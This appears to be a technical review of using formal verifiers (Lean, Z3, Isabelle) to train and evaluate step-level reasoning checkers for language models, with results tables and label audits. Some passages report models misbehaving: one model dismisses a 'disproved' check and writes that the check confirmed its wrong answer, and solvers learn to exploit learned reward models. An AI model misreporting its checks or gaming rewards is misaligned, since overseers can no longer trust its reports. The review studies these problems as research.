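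The abstract describes FLV as penalising fallacies during reasoning, but no term in the formula depends on whether a step passed its check. Suppose three solutions give the right answer in the same words, but one passes three checks, another ignores three "disproved" results, and the third runs no code. All three get a reward of 4. The checks can affect the reward only if their output leads the model to a different answer.

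Training behaviour is consistent with this. The average number of checks per solution fell from 2.3 to 1.9 in the first 40 training steps. Cao and colleagues also report that the share of "satisfiable" steps rose from 14.7% at training step 20 to 17.0% at step 60, which they interpret as sounder reasoning. The rise is small, and the measure is ambiguous because Z3 also returns "satisfiable" when it finds a counterexample, as in the example about Diana.

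### Results, and how much comes from using tools

The team compared FLV with models trained on the same problems using prose alone. All the models here start from Qwen2.5-7B. SimpleTIR, from another team, was trained with reinforcement learning to use Python for mathematics. The figures are percentages, and the average covers six benchmarks, including two not shown.

| Model | KOR-Bench (logic) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | Average of six |
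|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 13.2 | 60.2 | 6.5 | 29.3 | 30.0 |
| Prose, fine-tuned | 30.4 | 56.6 | 8.5 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| FLV, fine-tuned | 48.0 | 77.2 | 20.0 | 32.3 | 49.8 |
| Prose, after reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 54.4 | 4.8 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| FLV, after reinforcement learning | 51.0 | 78.6 | 20.8 | 35.4 | 51.9 |
| SimpleTIR | 37.0 | 82.6 | 41.0 | 22.7 | 49.4 |

FLV leads the prose model by 13.5 points after fine-tuning and 14.9 after reinforcement learning, so most of the advantage existed before reinforcement learning. The prose baseline is also weak. It scores below the untrained model on MATH-500, and its average is lower than the 43.7% that Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scores.

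FLV differs from that baseline both in verifying reasoning and in letting the model run code to calculate. The experiment has no version that runs code without checking the reasoning, so it can't separate the two effects. SimpleTIR averages only 2.5 points below FLV and does much better on AIME. FLV does better on logic and science, but its training data also covered those subjects.

Another comparison suggests that access to code helps by itself. With the FLV format, the base model averaged 42.7% after reinforcement learning alone, higher than the prose model scored after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

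Cao and colleagues report that symbolic and logical libraries account for 62.5% of FLV's library use, compared with 42.5% for SimpleTIR. But this category includes SymPy, which FLV's prompt recommends for calculations, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model verifies its reasoning.

### Compulsory and optional checks

In the first version of the training data, every module had to end with an explicit verdict such as "proved" or "disproved". This made the solutions repetitive and hurt performance in mathematics. For example, instead of adding two numbers, a model would write their sum and use Z3 to prove it.

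One problem the model failed was to find the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10. The smaller cubes, 1 and 8, don't work because such a sum is always a multiple of 3. The model answered 81, which isn't a cube. Its code ran an irrelevant Z3 query about 3 × 27³ and printed "DISPROVED: The reasoning contains a logical error". The model then wrote that, on closer inspection, the check had confirmed 81.

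Cao and colleagues say the added complexity of writing a formal check distracted the model from simple arithmetic. The example also shows that a model can read a negative verdict and dismiss it.

The team then changed the training data so that the model could calculate directly and use formal checks only where they helped. They instructed Claude not to use Z3 for arithmetic with specific numbers, since a program that calculates −6 and then proves that −6 equals −6 tests nothing. Claude was to use Z3 only for claims such as an identity that should hold for all values, and to use code at most four times per solution. Mathematics scores rose substantially, without a notable drop in logic performance.

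The new format both removed compulsory verdicts and encouraged direct calculation, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change helped. The problem may be less severe when separate software writes the checks, as in Safe, because the solver can then write its solution normally. Running checks during reasoning also made reinforcement learning take about twice as long as it did for a comparable model without tools.

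### Explanations that carry a verdict

A model trained on prose and verdicts together may still write prose that doesn't match its verdicts. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models so that a simple classifier could predict a verifier's verdict on an explanation from their internal representations of it.

In the Lean experiment, the classifier predicted whether Lean accepted a proof with 100% accuracy, compared with about 50% without the special training. The researchers then paired valid proofs with explanations written for failed ones, and failed proofs with positive explanations. The classifier's prediction matched the explanation every time, even though Lean's result was the opposite.

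In a similar experiment with code, the classifier recovered facts about a program, such as its running time, with 98.6% accuracy. But the model's explanations often described a different program. Given a sorting program, one model correctly labelled its running time and then wrote that the program "computes the sum of a list with a single pass". The explanations gave the right running time about 18% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

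The researchers deliberately trained the model on mismatched explanations, which partly explains the poor prose. The more general finding is that the extra training signal could not correct the prose, even at 10,000 times the weight, because it acted on the model's internal representations rather than the words it produced. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest using reinforcement learning to reward claims in the written text that a verifier can check.

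## Lean verdicts as labels for a learned step verifier

Developers can also run Lean once, offline, to label the steps in a large set of proofs, then train a PRM on those labels. The PRM takes only ordinary prose as input, so it needs no translator or prover. It can score any step, but its scores are predictions and lack the guarantee of a Lean proof.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues carried out the fullest test of this approach in October 2026, with a dataset and a family of verifiers called LeanPRM.

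### How LeanPRM labels a proof

The process starts with theorems that already exist in Lean, so there is no problem statement to translate. For each theorem, a Claude model (usually Sonnet 5) writes a proof in one pass. Each numbered step pairs a sentence of prose with the Lean line that carries it out. The prose must make sense as a proof by itself and must not mention Lean.

The model gets no feedback from Lean while it writes. It would use the feedback to fix its mistakes, and the verifier needs examples of mistakes to learn from. The prompt never asks for deliberate errors, so the mistakes are ones the model made while trying to write a proof.

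Lean then compiles the proof. If it reports an error, a second model decides whether the fault is in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. It can try once to fix a mechanical fault, such as a missing bracket, without changing the argument. If the proof compiles, the second model checks that the prose and the Lean code describe the same mathematics.

Steps before the first failure get the label "correct". The failing step and all later steps get the label "incorrect". One theorem in the training data says that for every k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its own divisors. Here is a shortened version of the model's failed proof:

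| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Let N be any bound. | Correct |
| 2. Try n = 1. | Correct |
| 3. It remains to show that 1 > N and that 1 divides the sum. | Correct |
| 4. Show that 1 > N by direct evaluation. | Incorrect |
| 5. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so the sum is 1, which 1 divides. | Incorrect |

Step 2 makes the proof impossible to complete, but Lean accepts the step because choosing a candidate breaks no rule. Step 5 is true but comes after the failure. The labels therefore show where Lean stopped accepting the proof, not how good each sentence is by itself.

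The original wording of step 4 also describes the step as "the weak point of this attempted construction". A verifier could learn to spot such phrases instead of checking the mathematics. The team removed incorrect proofs whose failing step contained words that flagged the error, such as "invalid" or "unjustified", but this proof passed the filter.

### From 17,800 statements to 10,634 proofs

| Stage | Number remaining |
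|---|---|
| Theorem statements | About 17,800 |
| Proofs with labels | 13,940 |
| After removing duplicates, empty proofs and prose with telltale wording | 13,007 |
| After removing proofs that failed first for a formal reason | 10,634 |

The final dataset has 6,370 correct proofs and 4,264 incorrect ones, with 152,005 labelled steps in total.

About 22% of the statements produced no labelled proof. The pipeline discards a proof if the statement is ill-posed, the output is malformed, or the prose and the Lean code disagree. The last stage also removed 2,373 of the remaining 6,637 incorrect proofs (35.8%) because the second model had attributed the errors to the Lean code. The published shares for the four formal error classes add up to 34.8%. The missing percentage point is probably failures recorded without a class, which the paper's appendix mentions.

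Only about 60% of the statements therefore led to a usable proof, even though the theorems were already in Lean and a strong model wrote each sentence together with its formal version. The task is harder when a checker has to translate someone else's solution.

A learned verifier would be most useful for arguments that are hard to express in Lean, and the discarded proofs probably include many of these. All the training labels come from proofs with a Lean version, and most of the theorems concern algebra, inequalities, number theory or the existence of some object. The verifier has to extrapolate from these theorems when it scores an argument based on a diagram.

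The two main sources also differ sharply in their share of correct proofs. NuminaMath supplied 3,978 incorrect proofs and 1,334 correct ones, while Lean-Workbook supplied 284 incorrect and 4,787 correct. A verifier could therefore score well by recognising the type of problem and ignoring the proof. To prevent this, the team repeated examples of the rarer verdict within each source until both verdicts were equally common.

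### Training the verifier

The verifiers are Qwen3 models. A verifier reads the theorem and the numbered prose steps, reasons about them, labels every step, and gives an overall verdict. The team trained it with GRPO, using this reward:

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{verdict}}$$

R_verdict is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof that contains an error, R_step is R_c × R_i, where R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof without errors, R_step is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

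The paper gives an example with six steps, of which steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 gets a reward of 0.65. The other rows apply the same formula:

| Steps flagged | R_c | R_i | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | Right | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | Right | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | Right | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | Right | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | Wrong | 0 |

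Multiplying the two shares keeps the reward low for a verifier that gives every step the same label. On a correct proof, wrongly flagging even one step reduces the reward to zero, because a verifier that flags any step must also reject the proof.

### Results against human labels and frontier models

For comparison, the team trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on PRM800K's human labels, with the same method and number of updates (500). They also gave the same instructions, without any training, to four frontier models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

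| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (200 held-out proofs) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify (difficult open-ended problems) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |
| PRMBench (first error in a solution) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| *ProcessBench* (first error in a solution) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |

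The measures differ between rows. On LeanPRM-Bench, the verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct proofs and the accuracy on flawed ones. A verifier that always gave the same verdict would have a balanced accuracy of 50, so the untrained model's 37.1 probably reflects many answers in the wrong format, which count as errors.

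Training the verifier on Lean labels gave better results than training it on human labels on four of the five benchmarks. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are the best evidence that the verifier generalizes, because LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the training data.

Training on Lean labels barely raised the model's score on *ProcessBench*, while training on human labels raised it by almost nine points. An 8-billion-parameter verifier also did not improve on this benchmark, scoring 79.5 before training on Lean labels and 79.3 after. This matters for rewards because *ProcessBench* contains ordinary step-by-step solutions, like those a model writes when training on problems with known answers.

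Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that the benchmark defines an error differently. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas LeanPRM counts any unjustified step. In a longer training run, the number of flags placed before the benchmark's first error rose from 158 to 236 to 379. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and the training data also changed between the first two measurements. PRM800K has another advantage on the benchmark because its solutions closely resemble those in *ProcessBench*.

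The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain on proof benchmarks comes from Lean's labels. Some of it may come from training on proofs, since LeanPRM contains proofs while PRM800K contains short solutions with final answers. Separating the two effects would require training on the same proofs with labels from a language model, which the team acknowledges it did not do.

A language model could be a strong alternative to Lean as a source of labels. Sonnet 5, which wrote most of the training proofs, beat the trained verifier on all four external benchmarks with prompting alone. The small verifier's main advantage is that it costs less to run on thousands of solutions.

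Training the model to solve problems did not make it a better verifier. The team trained another copy of the model to find final answers, and its accuracy on validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. But its score on LeanPRM-Bench stayed at about 48, and it did worse than the untrained model on the other four benchmarks.

The verifier also gave a small gain in best-of-N selection on 30 olympiad problems, where it chose among proofs that human experts had graded. With 16 candidates per problem, it selected a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random selection and 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels. The verifier trained on human labels accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only about 30% were correct, so its choices were close to random.

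### What a blind audit found in the labels

The team used Claude Opus 5 to audit the labels. In the first audit, Claude looked for the first error in each proof without access to the labels. The proofs came from the pool as it stood before formal failures were removed. Claude found an error in 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

The second audit examined individual steps. Opus 5 received the flagged step and the steps before it, and judged whether the flagged step was both true and adequately justified. It did this for 30 steps in each of six error classes:

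| Reason recorded for the first failure | Steps judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal: rewrite in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Formal: misapplied theorem | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Formal: other | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Formal: misuse of automation | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Mathematical: unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Mathematical: invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

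Most of the formal failures were false alarms. In one, the model used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but Lean rejected the way the model cited the library theorem. Because of these results, the team removed all four formal classes.

The two mathematical classes stayed in the dataset, although Opus 5 judged 43% of the sampled steps to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that most of these were correct steps whose Lean code had failed, and that the second model had wrongly attributed the failures to the mathematics. With only 30 steps per class, the true rate in either class could plausibly be between about 27% and 61%.

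These two classes make up about half of the incorrect proofs in the final dataset. The audit did not cover the other four mathematical classes, which include false algebra and missing cases. If the 43% rate held for all six, about 1,850 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs would have a sound step marked as their first error. Every step after the mislabeled one is also labeled "incorrect". If a proof mislabeled this way were fully sound, a verifier that accepted it during training would get a reward of 0, while one that repeated the wrong label would get 1.

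The same problem affects LeanPRM-Bench, half of which consists of incorrect proofs from this pipeline. If the labels misplace the first error in 43% of those proofs, even a perfect judge of mathematics would match the labels on only about 78% of the benchmark. The frontier models scored 72% to 80%, so some of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

One printed example supports this. The task is to show that any 1,985 different numbers, all with prime factors below 26, include four whose product is a fourth power. Nine primes are below 26, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. Step 5 repeatedly removes two numbers with the same pattern and claims that n numbers yield at least (n − 512)/2 pairs. The benchmark marks this step as the first error, for lack of justification. But the argument is sound, because two numbers must share a pattern whenever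 more than 512 remain.

The gap is in step 6, which takes the square root of each pair's product and assumes there are as many different roots as pairs. Different pairs can have the same root, since 2 × 18 and 3 × 12 both equal 6². Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged step 6 as the first error, and the benchmark counts both as wrong. A LeanPRM verifier from the longer training run flagged step 5 and got full marks.

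The true share of false alarms could be higher or lower than the audit's estimate. The only judge was a model from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may miss the same errors they do. The prompt for the second audit also disclosed that a proof checker had flagged the step, which could have made the judge more likely to find fault.

Human experts found similar false alarms in *LeanSide* (2026), a Lean-based assistant. They reviewed 137 written proofs from its user studies and judged 56 fully correct. The system had marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

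The labels for correct proofs look much more reliable, with only 1 in 52 disputed. But the team did not remove Lean lines that used "sorry", which lets Lean accept a statement without a proof. They found one training proof labelled correct that contained it. In an incorrect proof, a "sorry" before the first failure could also cause an unproved step to be labelled "correct".

A stricter pipeline could label a step incorrect only when Lean refutes it. That would remove many false alarms, but it would also miss unjustified steps that happen to be true, which a proof verifier should learn to catch.

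### FoVer: learning from formal solutions

LeanPRM needs prose and Lean code that match. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FoVer, a method that avoids this requirement by training PRMs on formal solutions and testing them on prose.

Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the solutions. Half of the 40,000 labelled steps come from logic problems in symbolic notation, which Z3 checked. The rest come from Isabelle proofs that grade-school word problems have particular answers. In each set, 50% of the steps are wrong.

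To test one step of an Isabelle proof, a program replaces the proofs of all the other steps with "sorry", so Isabelle checks that step as if the others were right. A sound step after an error can therefore still get the label "correct", unlike in LeanPRM. Isabelle takes about three seconds to check a step, and Z3 handled all the logic data in under ten minutes.

These labels don't depend on a translation of the written solution. The Isabelle labels are less certain than Z3's, because a true step can fail when its proof command is too weak to prove it.

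The team then fine-tuned the same two models to label each step with the word "correct" or "incorrect". The model's probability for "correct" is the step's score. On *ProcessBench*, they measured AUROC, the chance that a PRM scores a randomly chosen sound step above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. They also had each PRM choose among seven solutions and measured the accuracy of the final answers:

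| Test | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProcessBench*, AUROC | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Best of seven, four mathematics sets | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Best of seven, two logic sets | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |

Training on formal text clearly helped the models detect errors in prose, even on olympiad problems much harder than the training data. Final answers improved by only about 1.5 to 2.5 points. Kamoi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the PRM's simple output, which is the same one-word judgement for formal and ordinary text, so the PRM doesn't learn to write in symbols. About 10,000 steps were enough for results close to those from the full dataset.

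For mathematics, the paper compares each PRM with the same model before fine-tuning, which is a weak baseline. It also compares FoVer with PRMs trained on human or sampled labels, but only on tasks far from FoVer's training data. On three general reasoning tasks, the Llama version of FoVer averaged 80.0%, compared with 77.2% for the best competing PRM built on Llama.

FoVer also made the models stricter. One solution required a whole number between 4.2 and 245/45 = 5.444…, and rounded the upper value to 5.44. The rounding does not change the answer, but the trained Llama PRM gave the step 0.68, while the untrained model gave it 1.00. A solution's score is the lowest score of any of its steps, so one harmless approximation can make a good solution rank below a worse one.

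### VeriBound: a limit on the error

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain FoVer's transfer to new tasks with a mathematical bound on the PRM's error. In simplified form, it is

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \Delta + D\,(1 + 2L) + \text{terms that shrink with more data}$$

E_train is the PRM's error on the formally labelled training steps, and E_new is its expected error on the new task. Δ is the share of training labels that are wrong. D measures how different the training steps are from the new ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L measures how sharply the PRM's score can change between similar steps.

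The derivation assumes that the loss for each error is between 0 and 1 and that formal verdicts change smoothly with the representation of a step. The second assumption is questionable, because changing one minus sign can make a proved step false. The bound also requires the correct label for a step to be the same in both settings, and FoVer's treatment of rounding violates this condition.

The larger problem is D, the greatest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of steps. The set of all steps written in formal notation includes every FoVer training step and almost no prose steps, so D is close to 1. The bound then permits an error of about 1 or more, so it doesn't restrict the error.

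The paper's tables instead use values of D from 0.05 to 0.30. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. One row gives a transfer accuracy of 78.6%, which implies an error of 21.4%, but also lists an "empirical error" of 8.2% and a bound of 16.8%.

The bound is therefore of little use for predicting how well a verifier will perform. Its structure still illustrates that adding more data of the same kind does not remove wrong labels or a mismatch between tasks. A larger LeanPRM dataset built in the same way would contain the same kinds of false alarm.

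### Using the verifier as a reward

No published experiment appears to have trained a solver with a verifier whose labels came from Lean, Isabelle or Z3. Kamoi and colleagues tested error detection and selection, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mention reward models only as future work.

The practical case for trying it is strong because a LeanPRM verifier judges a whole solution in one call. A GRPO group of 64 ten-step solutions needs 64 calls, compared with about 5,000 for Safe, although each call includes some written reasoning.

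In the closest experiment, Rahman and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to label the steps. They had it check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the team's own annotations on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The team trained PRMs on these labels and used them to reward a 7-billion-parameter solver. The solver averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with a PRM that wrote out its reasons, 44.1% with one that gave only verdicts, and 43.9% when the reward came from known answers. A learned step verifier can therefore be a useful reward, although the solver learned to exploit it under some of the team's reward formulas.

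*VeriGate* reports a less encouraging result from training a solver directly on a PRM's combined step scores. The scores rose, but the share of correct answers stayed flat. The PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions scored low.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the general objection that a PRM is itself a learned model, so it brings back the opacity and the risk of gaming that automatic answer checks had removed. Formal labels can make the training data more accurate, but they don't control how the PRM behaves on unfamiliar text. LeanPRM's incorrect proofs contain ordinary mistakes from one model family, which may look quite different from steps that a solver has learned to write for reward.

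LeanPRM's strictness could make it harder for the solver to earn reward for unjustified steps. About a third of its incorrect proofs fail first at an unjustified assumption, so the verifier may reject a step such as "the remaining cases are similar", which a Lean checker might leave unscored. But the same strictness could penalise sound steps that omit routine detail, and push the solver towards long, over-explained solutions.

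LeanPRM's labelling rule is also poorly suited to rewarding individual steps. It trains the verifier to reject every step after the first error, so if the verifier wrongly rejected an early step, all the later steps would lose their credit too. FoVer's rule suits this purpose better because it judges each step as if the others were correct.

A developer who tried this could keep running Lean on a sample of solutions during training and count the steps that Lean refutes but the verifier accepts. A rising count would suggest that the solver was learning to exploit the verifier. The test would miss any exploitation in steps that have no Lean version.
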